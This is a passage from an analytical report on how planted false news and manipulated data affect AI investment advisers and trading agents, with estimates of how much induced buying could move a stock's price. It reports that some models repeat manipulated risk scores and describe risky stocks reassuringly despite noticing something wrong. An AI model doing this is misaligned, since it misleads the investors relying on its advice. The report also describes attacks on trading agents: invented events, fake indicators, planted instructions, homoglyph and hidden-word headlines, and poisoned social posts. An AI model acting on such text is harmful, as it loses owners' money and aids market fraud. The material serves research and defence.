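NDCG divides this total by the best total possible. Suppose a cautious investor gets three suitable stocks with grades of 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 4.76. Manipulated data then leads the adviser to replace the first stock with a speculative one that also has a grade of 3. The total is still 4.76, so NDCG doesn't change. It can't detect that the new stock is unsuitable because each stock has the same grade for every investor, however cautious.

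Wu and colleagues also calculated a version of NDCG that accounts for risk by counting an unsuitable stock as zero. In this example, the total would fall to 1.76. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the manipulation lowered ordinary NDCG only from 0.744 to 0.723, but it lowered the risk-adjusted version from 0.467 to 0.290.

Most of the models had presumably learned that Tesla is a volatile stock, but when they cited a risk score, they repeated the manipulated number 80% of the time. According to *Sell Me This Stock*, Claude Sonnet noticed something wrong in about 2% of turns but still made the same recommendations. It also described risky stocks in reassuring terms in 69% of turns, compared with 14% for the smallest model, so the more capable model's bad advice could be more convincing.

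In a part of the experiment closer to planted content, Wu and colleagues changed only the headlines that Claude Sonnet received, not the numbers. Its new recommendations differed from the originals by 0.176 on a scale where 0 means identical lists, compared with 0.384 for the full attack. When the researchers repeated conversations without any manipulation, using the commercial models and others that they accessed online, the lists differed by 0.174 to 0.230. The headlines may therefore have had no effect beyond the model's usual variation, although the researchers treat the effect as significant.

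### From a changed forecast to advice to buy

None of these studies followed a planted claim about a stock from a changed forecast to a recommendation to buy. Zhang and Stadie came closest by deciding in advance how large a forecast had to be before an investor would act on it, such as 1.5% over five days. On 41 of their stock questions, one fake article raised the share of forecasts large enough to act on from 32% to 70%.

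But the researchers applied that rule themselves, and a model asked for advice might not follow it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can act inconsistently with their stated beliefs. A model's forecasts can also contradict one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested a model with 14 related questions about a stock on a given day, for 100 combinations of stock and day. In 48 of them, the answers were inconsistent enough for a bettor to profit by at least 0.1% of the amount staked. The average profit was only about 0.2%, so these contradictions were usually small.

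A larger obstacle is that an adviser compares stocks. Suppose a false report of a contract raises the adviser's five-day forecast for a tiny battery maker from a 1% fall to a 3% rise. If it forecasts a 4% rise for a better-known company, it may still recommend that company. It may also rate the battery maker as too risky or suggest an index fund.

A fake article could have a large effect when an investor asks whether a particular company is a good buy, because the adviser has to judge news about that company, as in the forecasting studies. Manipulation should succeed less often when the investor asks which stocks to buy, because the promoted company then has to displace others, as in the test by Chen and colleagues.

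None of these studies tested the best models available in December 2026, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them. Schuster and colleagues used older open models, as did Lu and Zhang. Chen and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their results suggest that more capable models will be better at rejecting false recommendations. Zhang and Stadie tested newer models, all of which still followed a fake article most of the time.

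## Trading agents that act on false news

A trading agent can turn a false report into an order within seconds, while an investor who gets the same report from a chat assistant may hesitate, look the company up or forget about it.

Trading agents raise a, the share of readers who act, in the earlier formula for buying. N, the number of questions, also no longer depends on investors' curiosity, because an agent that checks the news every morning reads whatever has arrived.

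### Brokers that accept AI agents

Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, announced on 27 May that customers could connect another company's AI agent to a dedicated account and let it place orders. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps and services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can check the account's value and buying power and place several types of order. Quartz (2026) adds that agents may scan analyst notes for opportunities, so what they read can affect what they buy. A Robinhood vice president told Fortune (2026) that the service was at first mainly for technically skilled customers.

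On 29 September Robinhood introduced trading agents inside its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026) names the models as GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8 and says customers need no technical knowledge.

A customer's settings determine whether a person approves each trade. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported at the May launch that agents could trade without this approval. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default, and lists continuous or scheduled trading as "coming soon". A customer who leaves approvals on can still stop a bad order, but may see only the agent's reasons and not the web page that they are based on. The agent can spend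 only the money deposited in its dedicated account, which also limits the loss.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have launched similar services. Interactive Brokers' announcement describes its product as "controlled by the client", so the brokers may differ in how much an agent can do alone. It is unclear how many customers at any of these brokers let an agent trade without approval.

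### A simple agent and 15 stocks

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study is the most detailed test of how false news affects a trading agent. They wrote a simple agent with about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, the inexpensive model that also wrote the reports in Zhang and colleagues' retrieval tests.

For each decision, the program gave the model a stock's recent prices, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and trading volume), the cash available, any shares held, and a block of news. The model had instructions to follow the price trend. It replied with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. It had no tools, so it could not search the web or open a company's filings.

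The researchers first recorded the agent's decision on each of 15 US stocks without any false text. They then added one false item to the news and ran the agent ten times. A run counted as a success for the attacker if the action or the number of shares differed from the original decision:

attack success rate = runs with a changed decision ÷ all runs

The agent's decision never changed in 150 reruns without a false item, so random variation explains little or none of the results, unlike in some of the forecasting studies.

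The main test compared 25 pieces of false information with 20 planted instructions, which are texts written to give the model orders, such as to ignore its rules.

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented event | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claimed change in mood about the stock | 50.7% |
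| All false information | 61.7% |
| All planted instructions | 13.8% |

Two invented events, a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run. The rate for planted instructions is slightly too low because a quarter of them were designed to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Without those, the rate would be 16.2%.

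### Why false news works better than commands

A command to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's existing instructions, which the model usually follows. A false report creates no such conflict, because the agent's job is to trade on prices and news. An agent that abandons a purchase after reading a false report of an arrest is doing what its owner asked. A true report should have the same effect, and the model can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

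The study does not fully separate information from commands. For example, the one-sided evidence came with an instruction to consider nothing else. The study also lacks a test with neutral text. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, neutral articles changed some forecasts, so some of the 62% could come from adding any text. But the planted instructions were also added text, and they changed only 14% of decisions, which suggests that the effect of adding text was small.

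A promoter benefits only if false news changes an agent's decision in the intended direction. Wang and Saxena tested how often this happens with 22 short texts that imitated real types of market news, running each three times on every stock. The texts changed 543 of 990 decisions, or 55%. In 474 of those cases, the agent took the action that the text favored, so the attack fully worked in 48% of all runs. In most of the other cases, bad news stopped the agent from making a planned purchase but did not make it sell.

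Rumors of specific events changed far more of the agents' decisions than vague opinions did. A rumor about export controls changed 87% of decisions and a rumor of a friendly takeover changed 78%, while general talk of the stock's momentum or coming collapse changed 22% to 29%. A promoter seeking a particular trade therefore has reason to invent a specific event, though this is also the kind of claim a company or regulator can most easily deny.

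False good news also tended to change more decisions than false bad news. An invented earnings success changed 71% of decisions, while an invented earnings disappointment changed 22%. An agent with cash and no shares can respond to good news by buying, but bad news may only confirm its decision not to buy. On this evidence, such agents would be more useful for a pump-and-dump than for a short-and-distort scheme.

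### How much the wording matters

Wang and Saxena also tested which features made a false report effective. They took five texts, paired each with a single stock, changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. The original report of the executive's arrest succeeded in every run, but it never succeeded when they removed either the source it mentioned or the words that made it sound urgent. Describing a report as unconfirmed cut the success rate by 60% to 80%, while a report's length made little difference.

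The paper concludes that the agent responds to superficial signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify. This may be right, but the fall from 100% to 0% comes from one text about one stock. The edits also changed the content of the news as well as its style. One of the "sources" removed was a halt in trading, which is important news in itself, and an arrest by federal investigators is more alarming than an arrest with no explanation.

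Lu and Zhang found that the publisher's name made no difference to their forecasters. This may be compatible with Wang and Saxena's result, because Lu and Zhang swapped one publisher's name for another in articles of several hundred words, while Wang and Saxena removed the source from an item of about 30 words, where it made up much more of the text.

### What the agent was about to do

The same false item could be very effective on one stock and nearly useless on another. Average success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than that between the most and least effective kinds of false information.

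Much of this variation came from what the agent already planned to do. It planned to hold (make no trade) on ten of the stocks and buy the other five. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of the decisions to hold but only 12% of the decisions to buy. The example of fake indicators that Wang and Saxena publish points to a rising price, which gives an agent already planning to buy no reason to change its mind, so the low figure isn't evidence that the agent recognized the fake. Invented events were the only kind of false information that worked well in both situations, changing 69% of decisions to hold and every decision to buy.

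The measure is less informative about selling. In the main tests, the agent owned no shares, and its instructions describe selling as a way to close a position, yet a change from hold to sell still counted as a success. In a separate test where the agent did own the stock, no attack changed its decision, because it was already planning to sell. So we can learn little from these tests about whether false bad news would make agents sell shares they want to keep, as a short-and-distort scheme requires.

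False news also changed more decisions when the owner chose a more aggressive trading style. On a set of five stocks, it changed 70% of decisions when the agent was told to trade aggressively, 55% at a medium setting and 28% when it was told to be conservative. The conservative agent never changed a decision to hold, but false news changed 70% of its decisions on the two stocks it was about to buy.

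### Results for newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated parts of the test on other models. They gave GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, five of the most effective texts on five stocks. The texts changed 45% of its decisions, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

The two invented scandals did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it did not already hold. On the three stocks that the paper describes as already held, they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions. This is the study's only sign that false news might make an agent sell. Fake technical indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions but none of those made by GPT-4o, the older model.

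In these tests and the main one, the false item came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real promoter would not add such a label, so the researchers ran another test with four models, three stocks and 12 texts. In that test, the same items appeared either with the label or as an ordinary headline at the start of the news.

| Model | Labeled, at the end | Unlabeled, at the start |
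|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude's result shows how misleading a labeled test can be, but the label may not explain the whole difference, because the item also moved from last place to first. The range of 46% to 72% doesn't describe false news in general, because the researchers picked the 12 texts that worked best on GPT-4o-mini. That range also can't be compared with GPT-5's 45%, which comes from a labeled test with different texts. GPT-5 might do worse with unlabeled items.

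Wang and Saxena argue that cheap models are the realistic choice for retail investors. A reasoning model costs more and can take seconds or minutes to decide, by which time other traders may have acted on the news. But Robinhood's customers can now choose GPT-6 or Opus 4.8 without writing any code, and an investor who trades once a day can wait a minute for a decision. Nobody has published results of this test on those models.

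### What the experiment leaves out

The 3,750 runs with false information repeat only 15 original decisions, one per stock on a single trading day. The agent's plans depend on the date. It planned to hold Amazon and Tesla in the main test but to buy both in a later one. Even with so many runs, results from another week could therefore be quite different.

The companies in the study are also much bigger than a promoter's usual targets. Six of the 15 were worth more than $1 trillion, and the "small" category covers anything below $20 billion. The study provides no evidence on whether false news about tiny companies would be more or less effective. An agent might be easier to fool about a tiny company because the agent's feed would contain little other news, but it might also refuse to trade the stock, particularly if its owner has told it to avoid risky ones.

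The researchers put the false item directly into the agent's news, so the agent always received it. If a planted item reached only one agent in five, and 48% of those made the trade it favored, fewer than one agent in ten would make that trade.

Nothing in the feed contradicted the false item. Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines in tests on three stocks, and the attack still succeeded every time. But those headlines came from a pool of 12 general market comments that did not mention the company. The researchers acknowledge that a feed in which the company denied the arrest would have been a better test.

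An agent that could search might find that denial, or notice that no news agency had reported the event, but many agents aren't built to check. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, the same researchers found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets. The forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt did run many searches, but they still often followed the fake article.

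Wang and Saxena then used a backtest, which replays a strategy on historical prices, to estimate the amount of money involved. An agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000 traded six stocks for two months while reading false news. Each piece of false good news led it to place about $16,000 of orders, which is close to its limit and equal to 32 of the $500 purchases in the earlier example. The size of the orders depends entirely on how much money the owner provides.

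When agents repeatedly read false good news, their owners' accounts finished an average of $1,309 ahead of an account whose agent read no false news, mostly because of a large gain on Micron. After repeated false bad news, they finished an average of $309 behind. The backtest used historical prices, which the agent's orders could not move, so it measures how much an agent would buy but not whether a promoter could sell at a higher price afterward.

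### Other attackers and other measures

Three other studies report how false or altered text affects automated trading, but they differ in what the attacker can do and what they measure. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered real headlines. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents misleading financial news and improves with practice. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) added posts to the social media that a team of AI agents was reading.

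| Study | What the attacker can do | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Add an item to the agent's news | Share of decisions that change |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter real headlines about one stock on one day | Change in a portfolio's return over 14 months |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoRedTrader) | Add misleading news every day, learn from the agent's reactions and edit its instructions | Share of decisions that change |
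| Sua and colleagues | Supply 15% to 75% of the social media posts that the agents read | Changes in forecasts and returns |

Rizvani and colleagues studied a more traditional trading program that combined a forecast based on past prices with news scores from a language model. The model matched each headline to a company and scored it as good or bad news. The program managed $1 million across ten large US stocks and earned 19.2% over 14 months when nobody interfered.

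The researchers tested two alterations that a human reader would not notice. The first replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the program no longer recognized the company. The second added negative words that a web page would hide from readers but a program would still read. The researchers repeated the simulation for every stock and day with relevant news, altering only that day's headlines each time.

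The study's best-known result is a 17.7-percentage-point drop in returns. Its abstract describes this as a reduction in annual returns, but the experiments measured the total return over 14 months. The drop was also the worst case, and came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. The average loss was 3.7 points with the substituted letters and 3.2 with the hidden words. Some attacks raised the return, including one that altered headlines about Nvidia on 29 February and raised it by 4.6 points.

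One day's headlines can matter this much because a changed trade leaves the program with different shares and cash, which affects its later trades. The attacker can't predict the outcome. Even in the worst case, the program made a profit of about 1.5%, so its owner might not suspect anything.

These results came from FinBERT, an older language model trained on financial text. Newer general models often did better. The substituted letters changed the return by an average of 0.5 points in either direction with OpenAI's o3, which usually recognized the altered company names, and by 2 points with GPT-5.

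Most stock promoters could not carry out this attack on established news, because it requires a dishonest editor or someone who can tamper with headlines between the publisher and the trading program. The researchers also surveyed 27 financial technology workers, and 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their industry uses. Altering those feeds would be much harder for a promoter than publishing a web page. Still, 24 of the 27 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade.

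AutoRedTrader gave the attacker even more power. It slightly altered real news about Bitcoin, such as by changing a figure or reversing a story's implication, and added the altered stories to the archive that a trading agent searched. After each round, it identified which changes had affected the agent and used them more often. It also edited the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which nobody could do just by publishing articles.

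Even so, over the 60 days in 2023 that the test covered, the attack changed only 16 daily decisions (26.67%). Without the edits to the agent's instructions, it changed 14 (23.33%). Each decision accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between versions of the attack mean little.

AutoRedTrader's items had to compete with real news in a search, so the lower rate doesn't show that this agent was safer than Wang and Saxena's. They made up 69% of the items the agent retrieved, but this isn't an exposure rate, which would be a share of runs. The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods of generating misleading news changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.7%.

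*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, reports a still higher success rate of up to 93.4%. But this rate measures how often a model misjudged whether a text was positive or negative, not how often anyone traded. The attacker also used the model's internal calculations to find the most effective wording, which someone who can only publish a page cannot do.

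### False news inside a team of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several AI agents. In one that Sua and colleagues built, separate agents analyzed social media, news and company finances. A coordinator combined their reports into a view of the stock, and other parts of the system checked the risk and placed the order. A false post could therefore affect a trade only if its influence survived several rounds of summary and review.

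The researchers ran this team on Apple's stock for one month in 2021, using GPT-4o-mini. Posts with randomly positive or negative claims did no consistent harm, and returns were slightly higher with them. Posts that were always negative had a much larger effect, cutting the team's return by 0.6 percentage points when they made up 15% of what the social media analyst read and by 4.4 points when they made up 75%.

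The coordinator only partly followed the analyst's reaction. When 75% of the posts were negative, the analyst's forecast fell by 1.41 on the study's scale, while the coordinator's fell by 0.59. The news and finance analysts had seen no false posts, so their reports probably pulled the coordinator back toward its original view. This protection would have been weaker if a promoter's claims had also reached the news analyst.

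A single agent that read all three kinds of information lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, even when only 15% of the posts were planted. Sua and colleagues conclude that single agents are the most fragile design. Their second experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, only partly supports this. The team lost less than the single agent when 15% or 30% of the posts were planted, but at 75% the team lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7.

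False claims can also pass through a team of agents without changing its trade. Wang and Saxena tested three ways of organizing such a team, and in every run the false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's report. The designs differed greatly in how often the last agent acted on it.

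## How much buying it takes to move a price

A single order from a person or a trading agent rarely moves a price far. A promoter needs enough buy orders for the same security, close enough together in time, to outweigh everyone willing to sell.

### How often people act on a tip

No published study shows how many people buy a stock after an AI adviser recommends it. The nearest figure comes from the Verasight poll, in which about 5% of Americans said they had made an investment based on AI research. Studies of older promotions provide more evidence about what people did with their money.

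In *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street*, Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2017) matched 470 pump-and-dumps with the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a German bank. Nearly 8% of the customers bought into at least one scheme, and about 2% did so in a given year. Buyers put an average of €6,449 into each scheme, or 11% of their portfolios, and lost an average of 28% of that money.

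The share who bought into any single scheme was far smaller, at no more than 0.06% of the customers on average. They made nearly 30,000 purchases during the first 60 days of the 470 schemes, or about 64 per scheme. However, the bank's records don't show who had seen the promotion, so the share of readers who bought could have been much higher.

Some of the buyers probably knew what they were doing. About 20% were day traders or other frequent short-term traders, who placed larger bets, sold sooner and got better returns. About 15% of buyers joined four or more schemes, losing an average of 24%. When BaFin, the German financial regulator, published warnings about particular promotions, trading fell sharply, but mostly among infrequent traders. A warning in an AI answer might similarly do little to stop someone who wants to gamble.

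Only a tiny share of spam emails promoting stocks seems to have led to a purchase. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) made a rough estimate from the most heavily promoted stock in their study. Investors traded $36,842 of it on the busiest day of promotion. Frieder and Zittrain assumed that each investor spent $100 and that spammers sent 10 million emails, which gives about 36 buyers per million emails, or 0.0036%. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate treats all of that day's trading as a response to the spam.

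People who ask an AI adviser what to buy are probably much more likely to buy than people who receive spam, because they are already thinking about investing and chose to ask. But many will only be curious, and others will ask several questions before they buy anything.

They may also spend much more than $100. In September 2026 the SEC sued two supposed AI trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of investors lost more than $15 million, so if "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the average loss was over $15,000. The platforms made no trades, so these were not pump-and-dumps. The victims also saw invented profits in their accounts and messages from supposed fellow investors in WhatsApp groups. That is far more persuasion than one AI answer provides.

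### Stock spam and Twitter

Frieder and Zittrain collected 1.8 million spam messages and found promotions for more than 500 over-the-counter stocks. They compared these stocks with 525 randomly chosen ones that nobody had promoted, using trading data from January 2004 to July 2005. The most heavily traded stock came from the promoted group 4% of the time on days without any promotion and 70% of the time on days with promotion.

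Prices rose until the busiest day of each campaign and then fell. In the more concentrated half of the campaigns, a spammer who bought the day before the emails started and sold on the busiest day would have gained 4.29%. Someone who bought on the busiest day and sold two days after the emails stopped would have lost 5.37%, while the comparison stocks gained 2.44% over the same period. These figures exclude trading costs.

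Even on the 20% of days with the heaviest promotion, investors traded an average of only $3,439 of the stock. Frieder and Zittrain calculate that a spammer who put $1,000 into each of 420 campaigns would have made about $18,000, or $43 per campaign. Spam could be profitable only because it cost almost nothing to send and the same people could repeat it the following week.

Many of the emails disclosed in the fine print that someone had paid for the promotion and that the sender might be selling the stock, but people still bought it. Some may not have read the fine print, while others may have expected the email to bring in more buyers after them.

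Another early study, by Böhme and Holz, reached similar conclusions with fewer stocks. They found 391 promoted stocks but had usable market data for only 111. According to Frieder and Zittrain's summary, the price gain disappeared within four days. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009) add that trading in the 111 stocks increased with the number of spam campaigns. Sjostrom (2006), in *Stock Spam*, quotes Böhme and Holz's conclusion that the spammers' business model "actually works".

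Ardia and Bluteau (2023) found that promoting cryptocurrency pump-and-dumps on Twitter had notable effects on returns even before the main event. Investors who relied on Twitter were slow to sell once the price began to collapse, and they lost significantly more than other participants. AI advisers could bring in buyers later than Twitter does, because a planted page can keep appearing in answers after the promoter has sold. Those late buyers would lose money without adding to the promoter's profit.

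### Groups that pump a coin together

The largest and fastest price rises come from groups on the messaging apps Telegram and Discord. *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2019) identified nearly 5,000 pumps on the two apps. An organizer typically announces a time in advance but names the coin only then, and members rush to buy it.

*A new wolf in town* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2020) describes a pump of a small cryptocurrency called ChatCoin on 10 June 2018, by a group with around 63,000 Telegram members. Traders bought and sold $17,313 of the coin in the half hour before the group named it, and $2.69 million in the half hour after. The price peaked about 17 seconds after the group named the coin, roughly 55% above its earlier level, and was almost back where it started about an hour later.

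Dhawan and Putniņš found that prices rose by an average of 65% across 355 pumps in seven months, peaking after about eight minutes. They estimate that the organizers made around $6 million, or about $17,000 per pump. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, studied 500 pumps on three exchanges. Prices rose by more than 25% on average, trading volume rose more than 100-fold, and most of the effect disappeared within an hour. Li and colleagues regard the price and volume patterns in the two studies as consistent, so the gap between 25% and 65% may come from differences in the choice of pumps or in how the rise was measured.

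Li and colleagues also estimated who profited. Insiders, meaning people who bought before the announcement, earned an average return of 18% and about $10,000 per pump. Everyone else generally had to buy within the first 20 or 30 seconds and then sell quickly to make any money.

The members of these groups usually know they are joining a pump, and the organizers rarely invent good news about the coin. Dhawan and Putniņš conclude that overconfidence and a taste for gambling explain much of the participation. Li and colleagues found further evidence for this in records of individual buyers' trades. People who had done well in earlier pumps were more likely to join new ones, and lost more when they did.

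These groups can move even fairly large coins. The largest fifth of coins in Li and colleagues' sample had an average market value of $144 million, and their prices still rose 18%, probably because thousands of people bought within the same few minutes. AI chat assistants cannot easily produce a rush like that because they answer people at different times.

An organizer may also have to share the profit with strangers. Xu and Livshits (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, used 412 pumps to build a model that predicts which coin a group will choose. Trading on its predictions returned up to 60% on small investments over two and a half months. Li and colleagues found the next target hard to predict, so that return may be difficult to repeat. But anyone who spots a pump early buys cheaply and sells to the late buyers the organizer was counting on.

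| Promotion | Sample | Average price rise | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam (Frieder and Zittrain) | Over 500 over-the-counter stocks | 4.3% in the more concentrated campaigns | Buyers at the peak lost 5.4% within days |
| Crypto groups (Li and colleagues) | 500 pumps | Over 25% | Mostly gone within an hour |
| Crypto groups (Dhawan and Putniņš) | 355 pumps | 65% | Gone within one or two days |

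Promoters have used chat groups for stocks too. Finance Magnates' *Webull UK CEO Warns of “Disturbing Evolution” in Pump and Dump Scams* reports that four people in Australia pleaded guilty to coordinating a scheme on Telegram that targeted penny stocks in August and September 2021. In the United States, investment schemes apparently run through WhatsApp have contributed to volatile trading in the smallest listed companies, according to Claims Journal. In December 2025 the SEC warned about fraudsters who use group chats as a "gateway to investment scams". Neither news article gives the number of members who bought or the size of the price moves, so the crypto studies are better evidence of how much a group's buying can move a price.

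### The square-root rule

Traders who need to buy a lot of a stock use a rule of thumb to estimate how far their own orders will push up the price:

relative price change ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the value of the extra buying, and V is the value of the shares that investors normally trade in a day. The stock's daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of its price movement in one day. Y is a constant that is usually close to 1. Because of the square root, four times as much buying only doubles the price change.

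Suppose AI answers lead people to buy $250,000 of a small company's stock, which normally has $500,000 of daily trading and a daily volatility of 6%. With Y equal to 1, the price rises by 6% × √(250,000/500,000), or about 4.2%. The same $250,000 would raise the price of a large company's stock, with $10 billion of daily trading and 2% daily volatility, by only about 0.01%, or two cents on a $200 share.

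If each buyer spends $1,000, the promoter needs 250 buyers. If 2% of the people who receive the recommendation act on it, 12,500 people must receive it. These inputs are illustrative, and the total is very sensitive to them:

| Share of recipients who buy | Average purchase | Recommendations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6,000 | About 2,100 |
| 2% | $1,000 | 12,500 |
| 0.0036% | $1,000 | About 6.9 million |
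| 0.0036% | $100 | About 69 million |

The $6,000 purchase is close to the average stake in the German schemes, and the last row uses Frieder and Zittrain's assumptions about spam. The true value for AI advice probably lies between the first and last rows, but that range is very wide.

Even if the promoter gets all 250 buyers, the price would rise by 4.2%, which is less than the stock typically moves in a day. If the buying is spread over three months instead, the effect of the early purchases will probably have faded before the last ones are made. The stock's normal movements would also hide the effect, because a stock with 6% daily volatility typically moves by about 48% over 63 trading days if each day's movement is independent of the last.

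### Why the rule is rough for tiny stocks

The rule describes how orders from large investors affect prices in active markets, where those orders are usually a modest fraction of the day's trading, but the extra buying in the example is half of a normal day's trading. A tiny stock may also go days without a trade and then jump when one person buys, so its usual volume and volatility are hard to measure. If the promoter already owns most of the shares available to the public, there may be few other sellers, and a small purchase could move the price much further than the rule predicts.

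The crypto pumps suggest that the rule can also underestimate the effect of a sudden rush of buying. Dhawan and Putniņš found that trading on the day of a pump was about 13.5 times normal, so the extra trading was 12.5 times normal. If all of it had been buying pressure, the rule would predict a rise of √12.5 (about 3.5) times the daily volatility. The actual rise was about four times, even though much of the extra trading must have come from people reselling coins or selling after the peak. This is only a rough check, since it uses averages across very different coins.

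The rule also leaves out people who buy because the price is already rising. In the first pump-and-dump example, the price tripled from 20 cents to 60 cents. Under the rule, tripling the price of the small stock above would take more than $550 million of buying, an implausible amount for a stock that trades $500,000 a day. Real schemes that triple a price must depend on a shortage of sellers or on momentum investors. A promoter using AI advisers would therefore hope that the first few hundred buyers attract others who never saw the planted content.

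### The promoter's own selling

A promoter makes money only by selling, and selling pushes the price back down. Suppose the promoter in the example waits until the $250,000 of induced buying has raised the price by 4.2%, then sells $250,000 of shares. If selling lowers the price along the same curve by which buying raised it, the shares sell for an average of about 2.8% above the starting price, and the promoter gains about $7,100. Selling more than that would push the price below its starting level.

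That is about equal to the quarterly GEO fee for a listed company in the Caixin report, so the promoter would barely break even. The calculation also leaves out the cost of acquiring the shares, which the promoter's own purchases would have raised before the campaign began.

Frieder and Zittrain found signs of this effect in stock spam. Each additional spam report was associated with a 0.68% increase in their measure of unusual trading in 2004 and a 1.16% increase in 2005. But the associated increase in the day's return fell from 0.14 percentage points to 0.03. They suggest that by 2005 spammers were selling into the demand they had created, and that their sales canceled out much of the price increase.

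A promoter may be content to attract buyers even if the price hardly rises. Somebody who owns a large block of a thinly traded stock can find it hard to sell without causing a steep fall, and a steady supply of new buyers solves this problem. Insiders who received their shares cheaply, or as payment like the options Lidingo got from Galena, could profit at an unchanged price if planted content brought enough buyers.

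Choosing an even smaller stock makes the price easier to move but reduces the possible profit. If only $3,600 of a stock trades on a normal day, another $3,600 of buying would raise its price by about 6% at the same volatility. The promoter could then sell $3,600 of shares for a gain of about $144. This may help explain why Dhawan and Putniņš found that organizers preferred fairly illiquid coins but tended to avoid the most illiquid ones, where they would struggle to build up a holding.

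### Too few questions or too much competition

The 12,500 people in the example must all receive an answer that recommends the stock, which is harder than getting that many people to ask a question. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 460 varied questions about supplements, 10% of the reports recommended an invented compound. At that rate, the promoter would need 125,000 questions, and at a rate of 1%, the promoter would need 1.25 million.

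Planted pages tend to succeed less often on questions that more people ask, because they face more competition there. The table applies the 2% response rate and $1,000 purchase to three kinds of question about the small stock above. The numbers of questions and the success rates are invented.

| Question | People asking in one day | Answers recommending the stock | Buying | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
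| Is this company a good investment? | 300 | 60% (180) | $3,600 | 0.5% |
| Which small battery makers should I buy? | 5,000 | 10% (500) | $10,000 | 0.8% |
| Which stocks should I buy? | 1,000,000 | 0.1% (1,000) | $20,000 | 1.2% |

On these numbers, none of the three comes close to the $250,000 needed for a 4.2% rise. The broad question does best only because a million people ask it. If its success rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would do worst. AI companies don't publish how many people ask about particular stocks, so an outsider can't fill in this table with real figures.

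The same limit weakens short-and-distort schemes. Many people ask AI advisers about a large company, but those who don't own its stock can't sell it on bad news unless they sell short. The planted claim therefore has to reach existing shareholders, and the stock's heavy trading absorbs much of what they sell. A trader with options could profit from a small fall, but by the square-root rule even a 1% fall in the large company's stock would take $2.5 billion of selling. False news would probably have to reach professional investors as well to move such a stock.

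The estimates suggest that AI chat assistants would work better as one part of a campaign than as its only source of buyers. A group chat can send thousands of people to the same stock on the same afternoon, and much more than 2% of those who check the tip with an AI adviser could buy.

### When many agents trade at once

In this calculation, $250,000 of buying takes 12,500 recommendations to people. Sixteen trading agents could supply the same amount if each placed about $16,000 of orders, as in Wang and Saxena's backtest.

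But most agents would never receive the planted item or would not act on it. If 9.6% of them made the trade it favored, in line with the earlier estimate of fewer than one in ten, the promoter would need about 163 agents watching the stock. That is still far fewer than 12,500 people, but 163 agents watching the same tiny company may be hard to find, since their owners would have to choose that stock or let the agents trade almost anything.

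Wang and Saxena argue that one false post could push many portfolios in the same direction at once, because many agents read the same news under nearly identical instructions. They tested agents one at a time and did not measure this, but there are reasons to expect it. Agents that follow price trends would see the same prices, and Robinhood's built-in service offers only a few models, so thousands of customers' agents might run on the same one.

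Synchronized decisions can make a large price rise more likely even if the average amount of buying stays the same. Imagine 100 agents that each have a 10% chance of buying $16,000 of the small stock after reading a false report. If they decide independently, usually between 4 and 16 of them will buy, and the average total is $160,000. If they all react alike, there is a 10% chance that every agent buys, for a total of $1.6 million, and a 90% chance that none does. The average is still $160,000, but the rule predicts a price rise of about 11% when they all buy, compared with around 3% for a typical independent result. A promoter who could keep publishing new claims might accept many failures to get one rise of that size.

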